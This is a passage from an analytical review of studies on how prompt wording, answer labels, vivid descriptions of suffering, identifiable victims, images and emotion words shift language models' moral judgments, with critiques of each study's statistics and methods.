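Each cell below gives the percentage of "yes" answers to the trolley case, minus the percentage for the footbridge case.

| Model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
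|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 − 0 = 14 | 14 − 0 = 14 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 − 7 = 93 | 88 − 0 = 88 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 92 = 8 |
| o3-mini | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 71 = 29 | 100 − 53 = 47 |
| o3 | 86 − 5 = 81 | 94 − 6 = 88 | 94 − 43 = 51 | 97 − 9 = 88 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o has the smallest gap of the four models and o3-mini the largest. When the case is described, GPT-4o ties for the largest gap and o3-mini has the smallest. Visitors to the website in the 42-country study had a gap of 30 points. o3-mini's gap nearly matches theirs with the described cases, but is more than three times as large with the original prompts.

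The change in GPT-4o's gap comes entirely from its answers about the lever. With the original wording, it answered yes in 14% of runs and no in 17%, evaded the question in 48% and refused in 21%. The advisory form of the question, "Should I...?", can't be the whole cause of the non-answers, though Himmelreich attributes them to it because he thinks it sets off safety behaviour. The described version keeps that form, and GPT-4o answered yes to it every time. It avoided answering only when the prompt was a request for advice and also named the case without telling the story.

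For the other three models, most of the change is in the footbridge case. GPT-4o-mini almost never answered that the user should push the man, yet it called pushing permissible in 92% of runs. An act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do, so these answers don't contradict each other, although Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent. GPT-4o-mini's "yes" is also hard to trust, because the model kept answering "yes" to the trolley question even in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The change in o3-mini is harder to justify. Its approval of pushing rose from 2% to 71% when the prompt described the case, and describing a famous case that the model has already learned shouldn't alter the verdict.

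### What a refusal means

With the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused in 86% of runs, said no in 12% and said yes in 2%. Only 14 of its 100 replies contained a verdict. Let *L* be the share of runs in which a model approves of the lever, *F* the share in which it approves of pushing, and *R* the share in which it refuses the footbridge question. If the model never refuses the lever question, the gap it would show if it always answered lies between two limits:

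*L* − (*F* + *R*) ≤ gap ≤ *L* − *F*

For o3-mini, these limits are 12 and 98 points. The reported figure is the upper limit, which is correct only if o3-mini would have rejected pushing in every run where it refused to answer.

In the original prompt, the question is whether to push a person off a bridge, with no mention of a trolley. When Himmelreich described the case, o3-mini no longer refused at all and mostly answered "yes". A judgment against pushing should persist under a fuller description of the act. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that o1-mini's refusals most likely came from restrictions on violent content. That is plausible, because the original prompt looks a little like a request for help with a killing.

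Counting the refusals as hidden approval would be equally wrong. Himmelreich suggests that refusals may hide a utilitarian default, but when he reversed the answer order, refusals gave way to "no". Refusals by o3-mini fell from 86% to 52% while its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%, and refusals by o3 fell from 55% to 28% while its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. Under another change of wording, refusals gave way mostly to "yes", so a refusal is not evidence of either verdict.

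Other ways of handling refusals also have drawbacks. Garcia and colleagues deleted unclear answers from their larger set of dilemmas, but doing that here would leave only 14 of o3-mini's 100 replies. Barabadi and colleagues sent a standard follow-up telling the model to choose from the available options. This produces a verdict, but the model is then answering a different prompt from the one it answered straight away in other cases.

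### Different answers nine days apart

Himmelreich found that GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs on March 5, but in only 14% of 100 runs on March 14. The prompt and settings were the same, and OpenAI's system reported the same model version. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with the same snapshot, probably in late 2024. Outright refusals rose from 1.7% in their test to 13.7% on March 5 and 21% on March 14.

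Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed its safety filtering, which works outside the model, though he can't rule out other changes to how the company runs the model. OpenAI returns a code with each reply that identifies the configuration in use, but he did not record it. The drift doesn't affect his comparison of the four wordings, because he collected all of that data on March 14, but it could distort comparisons between models tested in different months. GPT-4o never approved of pushing in 2024 or on March 14, 2026, so the drift alone cut its measured gap from 42 points to 14.

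### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

Another weakness of the footbridge question is that a model may answer "no" because it tends to say "no", whatever the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. According to 404 Media, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction over action, than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded to ask the opposite.

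404 Media illustrates the tendency with an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", it has given opposite advice about the same situation. Cheung and colleagues also found both biases in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, and they suggest that the biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

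In the footbridge case, a model may answer "no" to "Should I push him?" because it is biased towards the word "no", towards inaction, or against harming someone by hand. Asking "Should I refrain from pushing him?" helps identify the first bias, since a model that merely leans towards "no" will now seem to recommend the push. It doesn't distinguish the other two, because either would lead the model to recommend refraining under both questions.

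It might seem that these biases must cancel out when a researcher subtracts one case from the other, because they lower approval of the lever as well. They generally don't, because a bias moves an undecided verdict much further than a settled one. Suppose that a model approves of an act with probability

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*v* − *b*))

where *v* is how strongly the model favours the act and *b* is its pull towards "no". Let *v* be 3 for the lever and 1 for pushing. The difference needn't reflect any aversion to personal harm, and could come from doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley.

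| | Lever | Push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (*b* = 0) | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| "Should I do it?" (*b* = 2) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| "Should I refrain?" (*b* = −2) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The lean towards "no" doubles the gap under one question and almost removes it under the other. Averaging the results from the two questions gives a gap of about 25 points, close to the unbiased figure. Omission bias inflates the gap in the same way, but it favours inaction under both questions, so averaging doesn't remove it.

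Neither bias seems to explain Himmelreich's results for GPT-4o. It approved of pulling the lever in 99 or 100% of runs once he described the case or asked about permissibility, whereas a strong preference for inaction or for the word "no" would have lowered its approval. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the study by Cheung and colleagues, also reports GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

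*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) seems to contradict the exception for GPT-4o. Braun asked five models, including the same GPT-4o snapshot, 3,394 English questions about legal texts, and concluded that all five lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. His counts don't support this well. A model that answers consistently will say "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two counts of "no" should add up to 3,394. For GPT-4o they add up to 3,453, only slightly more. For the other four models they add up to between 2,374 and 2,712, which indicates a lean towards "yes".

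#### Word, position and verdict in newer models

Answer labels can affect a model's judgments as much as the wording of the dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested Llama 2 7B on dilemmas about self-driving cars. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", most of the model's apparent preferences about whom to spare reversed. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, however, and newer models may not have this problem.

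*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, using about 1.35 million requests. It asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, varied whether "yes" came first or second, and in further runs replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Every model showed at least one bias related to the wording or order of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest difference between the "approve" and "oppose" questions, averaging 91 points. This came mostly from a bias towards the word "no" and partly from a bias towards whichever answer came last.

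GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the test of reversing the question, with a difference of only 8 points. But when the answers were neutral labels, it leaned by 42 points without reasoning towards whichever label affirmed what the question proposed. Such a model favours "I approve" when asked about approval and "I oppose" when asked about opposition. With "Should I push him?", this lean towards "yes" would make an aversion to personal harm look weaker than it is.

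The biases Huang found were largest in the dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, as the arithmetic above predicts. As a remedy, he let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify the replies. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of these replies, and when two classifiers from different companies both found a commitment, they always agreed on which one.

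### What survives rewording

In Himmelreich's results, the gap between the two cases has the same direction under every wording, with positive values in all sixteen cells of his table. They would stay positive even if every outright refusal to answer the footbridge question were counted as approval of pushing. GPT-4o also rejects pushing in all four wordings, with 0% "yes" answers. But the size of the gap and the order of the models change with the wording.

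Even the direction of the gap between the two cases may not hold when a study tells the story differently. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 dilemmas. In its footbridge case, a man named Frank can shove a stranger with a backpack onto the track. The paper's averages imply that o3-mini chose the shove in practically all of its 25 runs, and it also practically always pulled the lever. Its gap was therefore close to zero, compared with 29 to 98 points in Himmelreich's tests. One possible reason is that the lever case is written about "you" while the footbridge case is about Frank, so o3-mini was not advising the user to kill anyone by choosing the shove.

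The results for the older models are less clear. GPT-3.5 abstained in 75% of footbridge runs, so its gap is as uncertain as o3-mini's was with the original prompt. GPT-4 always pulled the lever. Engel and colleagues write that it declined to shove the man in 44% of runs and abstained in 50%, but their overall average for the three models is correct only if it chose to shove him in 44%. Its gap would then be 56 points.

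GPT-4 also approved, in every run, of a surgeon cutting up a healthy patient to save five others, but it may have been judging whether to pull a lever. Engel and colleagues had adapted the dilemmas without trolleys by adding a line such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." GPT-4's approval therefore may not mean that it accepts one of the most direct harms in the literature more readily than a push.

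### Whether deliberation works as it does in people

According to dual-process theory, deliberation helps people override an emotional reaction against pushing the man off the footbridge. Most people approve of pulling the lever anyway, so if deliberation worked the same way in models, it should raise approval of pushing and narrow the gap between the two cases.

Himmelreich's described cases fit this prediction. The two reasoning models approved of pushing in 71% and 43% of runs, and the two models without reasoning never did. Pfeffer and colleagues' results also fit, with 40% for o1-mini and zero for GPT-4o. The other wordings fit less well. When the question was about permissibility, o3 approved of pushing in only 9% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason, approved in 92%. GPT-4o's evasions explain the apparent utilitarian shift in the lever results, since GPT-4o-mini approved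 of pulling the lever in all 100 runs with the original wording. Himmelreich concludes that, on the trolley case, reasoning makes answers more consistent across wordings but not more utilitarian, which seems right for these four models.

These comparisons are also between different models. GPT-4o and o3 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, and either difference could explain why o3 is more willing to push. A better test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Huang did this with Claude Opus 5, rating its verdicts on a scale from −1 (always follow the moral rule) to 1 (always take the course with the better balance of costs and benefits). Maximum reasoning changed the average rating by only 0.06. It made the answers much more consistent, however, reducing the difference between the "approve" and "oppose" questions by 28 points in Opus 5, and reasoning reduced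 it by 70 in Sonnet 4.5. Because Huang's dilemmas range from sacrificial harm to assisted dying, a larger effect on verdicts that is confined to direct harm could be hidden by the average.

Models don't always reason under a setting labelled "reasoning". At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99% of Huang's requests. Studies that compare reasoning with direct answers need to report how much reasoning the model wrote.

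Engel and colleagues told the models to treat human dignity as absolute and never to weigh lives against each other. In the lever case, GPT-4 still always pulled the lever, whereas o3-mini went from almost always pulling it to never pulling it. If reasoning itself favoured utilitarian answers, the instruction should have changed o3-mini's answers less than GPT-4's. It seems more likely that reasoning helped the model apply whatever principle the prompt supplied, although comparing two models with different training can't establish that. A further test, suggested by the response times that Greene's group measured in people, would be to check whether a reasoning model writes more before a "yes" to pushing than before a "no", with no such difference for the lever.

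## Vivid descriptions of suffering

Sauter and Schirmer varied how the story presents someone's suffering and kept the question the same, whereas the trolley and footbridge studies varied how the prompt asked the question.

### One dilemma in several versions

In one of their dilemmas, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model chooses between killing him and refusing to. The vivid version adds one phrase about the hostages, "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording", without changing the two actions or their outcomes. Another version spells out the benefits of the killing, which "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes", and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

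The dataset's 138 vivid versions all come from dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. Only 34 of them, about a quarter, involve the rule against killing, and the person who would die may be guilty, as the gang's leader is. Another 33 involve the rule against breaking the law. Most of the others concern deceiving, disabling or confining someone, or neglecting a duty.

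Sauter and Schirmer measure the effect of each addition by the contextual preference shift, the probability of breaking the rule with the added detail minus the probability without it. Each probability is an average over the three phrasings of the question. If a model gives no usable answer to one phrasing, they enter 0.5 for it, which can produce a shift even when the model's other answers stay the same. For example, if a model spares the leader in every answer it gives but refuses to answer one phrasing of the vivid version, its probability of breaking the rule would appear to rise from 0 to 17%. Most models left fewer than 5% of answers without a verdict, so this matters mainly for Llama 2 7B, the clear exception.

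The same shift can change a model's majority answer to one dilemma but not to another. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 26 of 60 answers to one dilemma and 6 of 60 answers to another, and vivid detail adds 8 such answers to each, a shift of about 13 percentage points. The count rises to 34 in the first dilemma, so most answers now break the rule, but only to 14 in the second, where most answers still keep it.

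Sauter and Schirmer also calculate a flip rate, the share of dilemmas in which the model's majority choice changes between versions. A high flip rate may only mean that the model was already undecided. A model equally likely to choose either option in both versions would change its majority choice in nearly half of all dilemmas by chance. To check for this, they compare each model's flip rate with the share of plain dilemmas in which its probability of choosing a given option lay between 0.4 and 0.6. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were seldom in this range but often reversed their choices when the text described suffering or stated benefits, so chance is unlikely to explain their reversals.

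### How far the models moved

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025 with reasoning switched off. In the plain versions, 19 of the 22 tended to keep the moral rule. Added detail moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table covers the 108 dilemmas that have all the versions. The row for all models weights each provider by its number of models.

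| Provider (number of models) | Rule-breaking in plain version | Shift with vivid suffering | Shift with stated benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (4) | 46.5% | 4.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Alibaba (4) | 36.3% | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Mistral and derivatives (4) | 42.7% | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 46.7% | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| Anthropic (3) | 33.5% | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI (4) | 29.2% | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| All 22 models | 39% | 6.4 | 10.4 |

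An average shift of 6.4 points is too large to come from random sampling alone. The standard error of the shift in a single dilemma can reach 9 points, but over a hundred or more dilemmas, the standard error of the average is below 1 point.

The differences between providers are less certain, because models from the same company also differ. The standard deviation of the vivid-detail shifts is 3.8 points among the four OpenAI models and 4.6 among the four Mistral-based models, so a provider's average can easily be off by 2 points. Model size may explain part of the differences between providers. Among models with published sizes, the eleven with fewer than 10 billion parameters shifted by 4.6 points on average, and the four larger ones by 9.2. Three of Meta's four models are in the smaller-size group.

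Newer models from Meta and DeepSeek were more sensitive to added detail than their predecessors, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive. Vivid detail shifted GPT-5.1's responses by only 3.7 points, so the other three OpenAI models must have averaged about 10. Unusually, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to vivid suffering and family ties than to stated benefits.

The effect of vivid suffering also depended on the type of wrongdoing. Averaged over all the models, it raised the rate of choosing to confine someone by 9.0 points, to neglect a duty by 8.5, and to kill by 4.7. The increase for killing, whose dilemmas most resemble the trolley and footbridge cases, was the smallest for any rule with at least five vivid dilemmas. It was also less than half the 10.1-point increase in choosing to kill that stated benefits produced.

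Turning on reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of vivid detail in the two models where Sauter and Schirmer tried it. The shift fell from 3.7 to 3.1 points in GPT-5.1 and from 6.8 to 6.3 in Qwen3-8B. If vivid detail triggered a quick reaction that deliberation corrects, as dual-process theory suggests it does in people, reasoning should have reduced the shift more. However, both shifts were small to begin with, and Sauter and Schirmer do not report how much reasoning the models wrote.

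### Comparing the shifts with people's

The 132 people in the survey judged 20 of the dilemmas, and no one saw more than one version of the same dilemma. The instructions told them to go with their gut feeling. Most were young, and 86% had a European background. Participants chose the rule-breaking act 10.5 points more often with vivid suffering and 8.3 points more often with stated benefits. Most models' choices shifted more with stated benefits. Making the beneficiary a relative or friend had the largest effect on people, 12.2 points, and the smallest on models, about 5. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models are influenced more by reasons stated in the text than by the implicit cues that drive human intuition.

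The evidence for the human half of this contrast is weak. People shifted only 2.2 points more for vivid suffering than for stated benefits, and the 95% confidence intervals (4 to 18 points for vivid suffering, 4 to 13 for stated benefits) imply a standard error of about 4 points for that difference. The order reverses when the effects are measured by Cohen's *d* (0.69 for vivid suffering, 0.78 for stated benefits), because the effect of stated benefits varied less between dilemmas. There is more evidence that the models respond more strongly to stated benefits, but the gap is smaller in dilemmas like those in the survey, which involved only killing, confinement, law-breaking and duty. Averaged equally over these four rules, the models' shifts are 7.4 points for vivid suffering and 9.5 for stated benefits.

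Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the dilemmas in which vivid detail moved people most were also those in which it moved each model most. The rank correlations run from −0.33 for Qwen3-4B to 0.61 for OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model built on Mistral 7B. They are very uncertain with only 20 dilemmas. An approximate confidence interval for a rank correlation *ρ* over *n* dilemmas comes from converting it to

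*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)], with standard error √(1.06 / (*n* − 3))

then taking 1.96 standard errors on each side and converting back. For *n* = 20 the standard error is 0.25.

| Model | Correlation with human shifts (vivid detail) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.41 | −0.05 to 0.73 |
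| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.12 | −0.54 to 0.35 |

Only the first two intervals exclude zero, and chance alone would produce about one such interval among 22 models. The 22 correlations average 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the models' shifts were all unrelated to people's, the standard deviation would be about 0.23. We therefore can't tell from these data which models respond to suffering in the same places as people do.

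The human figures are also noisy. If readers were split equally among the four versions, about 33 people saw each one, and the human shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of roughly 11 points. The 20 human shifts have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so around half of their variance is sampling noise. Even a model with exactly the same tendencies as people would correlate with this survey at only about 0.7. A more precise comparison would need more people per dilemma as well as more dilemmas.

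Disagreements are larger in individual dilemmas than in the averages. One dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety", some GPT-4-series and Claude models went from never choosing the rule-breaking option to always choosing it. In a dilemma about assisted death, people changed their answers when the text stressed the patient's agony, but most models did not. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training kept those models from changing theirs. In another dilemma, a soldier is ordered to stand down while civilians are at risk. Added detail changed people's answers a lot but barely affected the models', possibly because the models treated the order in the story as an instruction to follow.

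### How much of the shift comes from emotion

A shift towards breaking the rule after an emotional clause need not come from the emotion. Since most models start below 50%, anything that made their answers less settled would pull them up towards the middle, and this would look like a greater willingness to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a line across the 22 models that helps to check this:

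P(break the rule, vivid) = 0.12 + 0.87 × P(break the rule, plain)

If a model already breaks the rule half the time, drift towards the middle can't raise that rate, yet the line predicts a rise to 55.5% with vivid detail. For a model that starts at 25%, the line predicts a rise of about 9 points. Drift could explain about 3 of those points, but not the other 5 or 6.

Sauter and Schirmer argue from the same line that the shift does not depend on how strictly a model follows the rules at first, because the 95% interval for the slope, 0.72 to 1.02, includes 1. But the interval also includes slopes at which strict models shift much more than lenient ones. The line is still consistent with their broader warning that following moral rules in plain dilemmas does not make a model resistant to added detail.

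The extra length of the vivid versions could also explain the shift. They average 49 words, compared with 36 for the plain versions, 46 for those with stated benefits and 38 for those about family or friends. Extra length isn't necessary for a shift, since the family versions are hardly longer than the plain ones and still moved models by about 5 points. Nor does a longer text always have a larger effect, because stated benefits moved models further than vivid descriptions did, with fewer added words. But no version adds a dozen irrelevant words to test the effect of length alone. The longer versions also all favour the rule-breaking act, so they can't show whether a model leans that way whenever a story gets more elaborate.

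The vivid clause carries information too. It tells the reader that the hostages are alive, that they are in distress at this moment and that they are asking for help. A perfectly calm judge could count these facts as reasons to act. Three other endings for the hostage case, each twelve words long like the original clause, would separate the possibilities:

- irrelevant detail: "whose last recording of them is two minutes long and quite clear";
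- the same facts in flat language: "with a recording confirming that they are alive, distressed and requesting help";
- vivid detail about the leader: "his terrified screams and desperate pleas for mercy already easy to imagine".

If emotional wording matters in itself, the original clause should have a larger effect than the flat one. The ending about the leader should make models less likely to choose to kill him, just as vivid descriptions of harm to the victim lowered people's ratings in Bartels's experiment. If a model became more willing to kill after that ending, it would be responding to emotional language regardless of whom the language describes. Until someone runs such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 6.4 points comes from length, information or emotional wording.

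### A named child against a statistic

Few studies have tested models on other forms of vividness, such as describing a single person instead of a large group. In psychology, the identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one identified person than to many people known only as a number. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested it on 16 models in March and April 2026, with 51,955 usable answers over ten experiments. In the basic experiment, a model had five dollars to donate and read either about one person with a name, an age, a home and a short life story, or about the millions affected by a food shortage. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified person and $3.79 to the statistical victims (*d* = 0.22). Individual models differed widely.

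| Model | To the named person | To the statistical victims | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
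| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Raiyan argues that training models to be helpful assistants amplifies the effect, based mainly on two Llama 3 70B models. The base model has learned only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned one has had further training to answer requests. The difference in dollars is only slightly larger in the instruction-tuned model, at $0.99 compared with $0.86, although *d* is about three times as large, at 1.38 compared with 0.47. Most of the increase in *d* comes from the instruction-tuned model's more consistent answers, as in the GPT-3.5 results. Its true preference may be somewhat stronger than the dollar difference shows, since it gave the named person the full five dollars and could not go higher. Even so, the evidence for amplification is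 much weaker than it appears from the *d* values. Opus 4.6's *d* of −0.30 also exaggerates the effect, because it comes from a difference of five cents.

#### Is the effect larger than in people?

Raiyan describes the average effect as about twice the human one in the abstract, but as close to it in the discussion. Both use a human figure of *d* = 0.10 for single victims, from a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley. That figure may be too high. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the best-known experiment on the effect. In that attempt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found no effect. Raiyan notes that their participants made hypothetical donations. The models' donations were also hypothetical, so this null result is the closest human comparison.

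A larger effect size (*d*) in models would also be unsurprising on any topic. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and the models consistently produced larger effect sizes than the human participants.

The difference between identified and statistical victims also depends heavily on the texts. With the same pool of models, it was 16 cents in one of Raiyan's experiments and $1.20 in part of another, where the victims lived in places like the United States. An average over models is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they would favour a named victim in a new text.

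#### What moves the donation

A name alone had little effect on how much the models donated. They responded more to a child's age and an account of her life than to details that identified her. Raiyan built up a description in six steps, from "a person in need" to a full story about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia. Adding the age raised the donation by 38 cents, perhaps because it turned the person into a child. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and the full story raised it again to $3.62.

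The models also did not favour single victims as people have in some experiments. Kogut and Ritov, whose design Raiyan adapted, found that identifying details raised people's contributions to one victim but not to a group of eight. Such details raised the models' donations to both, and with a full story the single victim and the group of eight each received about $3.59.

Raiyan's more direct evidence on emotion comes from prompts that, before the donation task, asked either for one-word feelings about things such as "baby" and "reunion" or for the answers to five sums. The named victim received $3.35 after the feeling words and $2.84 after the sums, while donations to statistical victims hardly changed. The story was the same in both conditions, so its length and content can't explain the difference. But there was no neutral task, so the feeling words may have raised donations or the sums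 may have lowered them.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the preference for the named victim from 17 to 42 cents. It raised donations to that person and left donations to statistical victims almost unchanged. In people, analytic thinking has tended to reduce this preference. Raiyan proposes that each emotional sentence a model writes leads to another, but has not yet examined the reasoning texts to test this. Another possible explanation is that the models were told to consider the impact of the donation, and five dollars can make a visible difference to one girl and almost none to millions. When they were instead told to reason about lives saved per dollar, the preference disappeared. Together with the small effect of reasoning on Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, this suggests that the instructions for reasoning matter more than whether a model reasons.

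Telling the models about the identifiable victim effect did not reduce it either. Their donations to the named person stayed the same and those to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap widened. Raiyan likens this to the human result. The warning also made people less generous overall, but they gave less to the identified victim.

### Pictures instead of text

Seeing a victim might have a stronger effect than reading about one. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B, on the same dilemmas in different formats. Each dilemma was a short text, a picture with the text written inside it, or a caption. For the caption, the model first described the picture and copied out its text, then decided from its own description.

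One experiment used nine dilemmas about saving some people at the cost of others and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1 when given text, but 30 to 35% of the time at every ratio when given pictures. Captions gave results close to those for text, so the extra detail in the scene did not cause the difference. LLaVA 34B, an older research model, acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent between text and pictures than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

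Yang and colleagues compare this loss of sensitivity to the fast, intuitive thinking of dual-process theory, but emotion is a doubtful explanation. The pictures are plain drawings in the style of a sandbox game and don't show suffering in detail. The two models that most clearly lost their sensitivity to numbers also settled at very different rates of action, whereas an aversion to harming a visible victim should have made both less willing to act. A model that failed to use the numbers when deciding would show the same lack of sensitivity. All six models could copy the text in the pictures accurately when asked, but they may have used it less when making a choice. Presenting the dilemma as a picture of the text alone, with no scene, would show whether the drawing has any effect. To test the effect of vivid suffering, researchers would then have to vary how much distress the scene shows while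 keeping the text the same.

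## Emotions attached to the narrator, the judge or the model

A prompt can also name an emotion without describing anyone's suffering. The emotion may belong to the narrator, whose act the model has to judge, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", or to the judge, as in "you are angry". The affect-as-information theory concerns only the judge's feelings, which the judge may mistake for evidence about the case. The narrator's feelings are part of the story, and a reader may have good reason to consider them.

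### One emotion word in front of the story

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested how narrators' emotions affect the moral judgments of seven models from 2024 and 2025. The study used one-line descriptions of 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge something they did. All were contested, meaning the dataset's estimates of public opinion show no broad agreement about the act.

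For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one of six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride, relief) and one of six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse, sadness). It then added each emotion to the situation with one of four templates: "Feeling joy, ...", "Out of joy, ...", "In my joy, ..." or an adverb such as "proudly". None of the versions explained why the narrator felt the emotion. The models rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

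The table gives the average change from the original rating, with the standard deviation across situations in brackets. The last column is the positive shift minus the negative one.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 (1.01) | −1.15 (1.64) | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 (1.56) | −0.52 (2.29) | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 (1.08) | −0.45 (1.12) | 0.92 |
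| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 (1.37) | +0.12 (1.35) | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 (1.44) | +0.15 (1.75) | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 (0.82) | −0.24 (0.79) | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 (1.09) | −0.17 (1.10) | 0.05 |

With so many situations, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.03, so even GPT-5.1's small shifts are not due to chance. Six models rated acts higher with positive emotions, and five rated them lower with negative emotions. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B rated acts slightly higher with either kind of emotion.

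The last column best measures the effect of valence because it compares the two emotional versions with each other. They differ from the originals in more than emotion. Many originals are fragments, such as "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet", while both emotional versions are full sentences about what "I" did, so the effect of that change largely cancels out when they are compared. Saim and Jiang did not include a neutral version, such as "On Tuesday, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", which would have measured the effect of the rewriting.

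A small average shift can hide large changes in individual situations. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its ratings by half a point on average when the emotion was negative, but its rating moved by three points or more, up or down, in over 20% of situations. Saim and Jiang describe Gemini-3-Flash as nearly immune. Its average shifts are close to zero, but this is because increases in some situations offset decreases in others, and the root-mean-square change in its ratings was about 1.1 points. Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs. Saim and Jiang used a low temperature of 0.2, but they do not report how much a model's rating changes when it is given the same text twice.

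The rating prompt probably enlarged the shifts. It showed the model all three versions together, told it to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", and asked for a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. This signaled that the emotion words might matter, even to a model that would have ignored "joy" if it had rated each version in a separate session. The prompt didn't specify which way the ratings should move, so the direction of the shifts is better evidence than their size.

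### Remorse and relief

Remorse and relief tended to have the opposite effect to the one their valence suggests. Remorse raised acceptability although it is unpleasant, and relief often lowered it although it is pleasant. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse acknowledges wrongdoing and so invites forgiveness, whereas relief implies that the narrator had expected trouble and knew the act was questionable. The same exceptions appeared in a further set of situations on which people broadly agree, where remorse raised ratings by 1.79 points in Qwen-3-30B and 0.76 in Llama-3.3-70B, and relief lowered them by 0.44 in Gemini-3-Flash.

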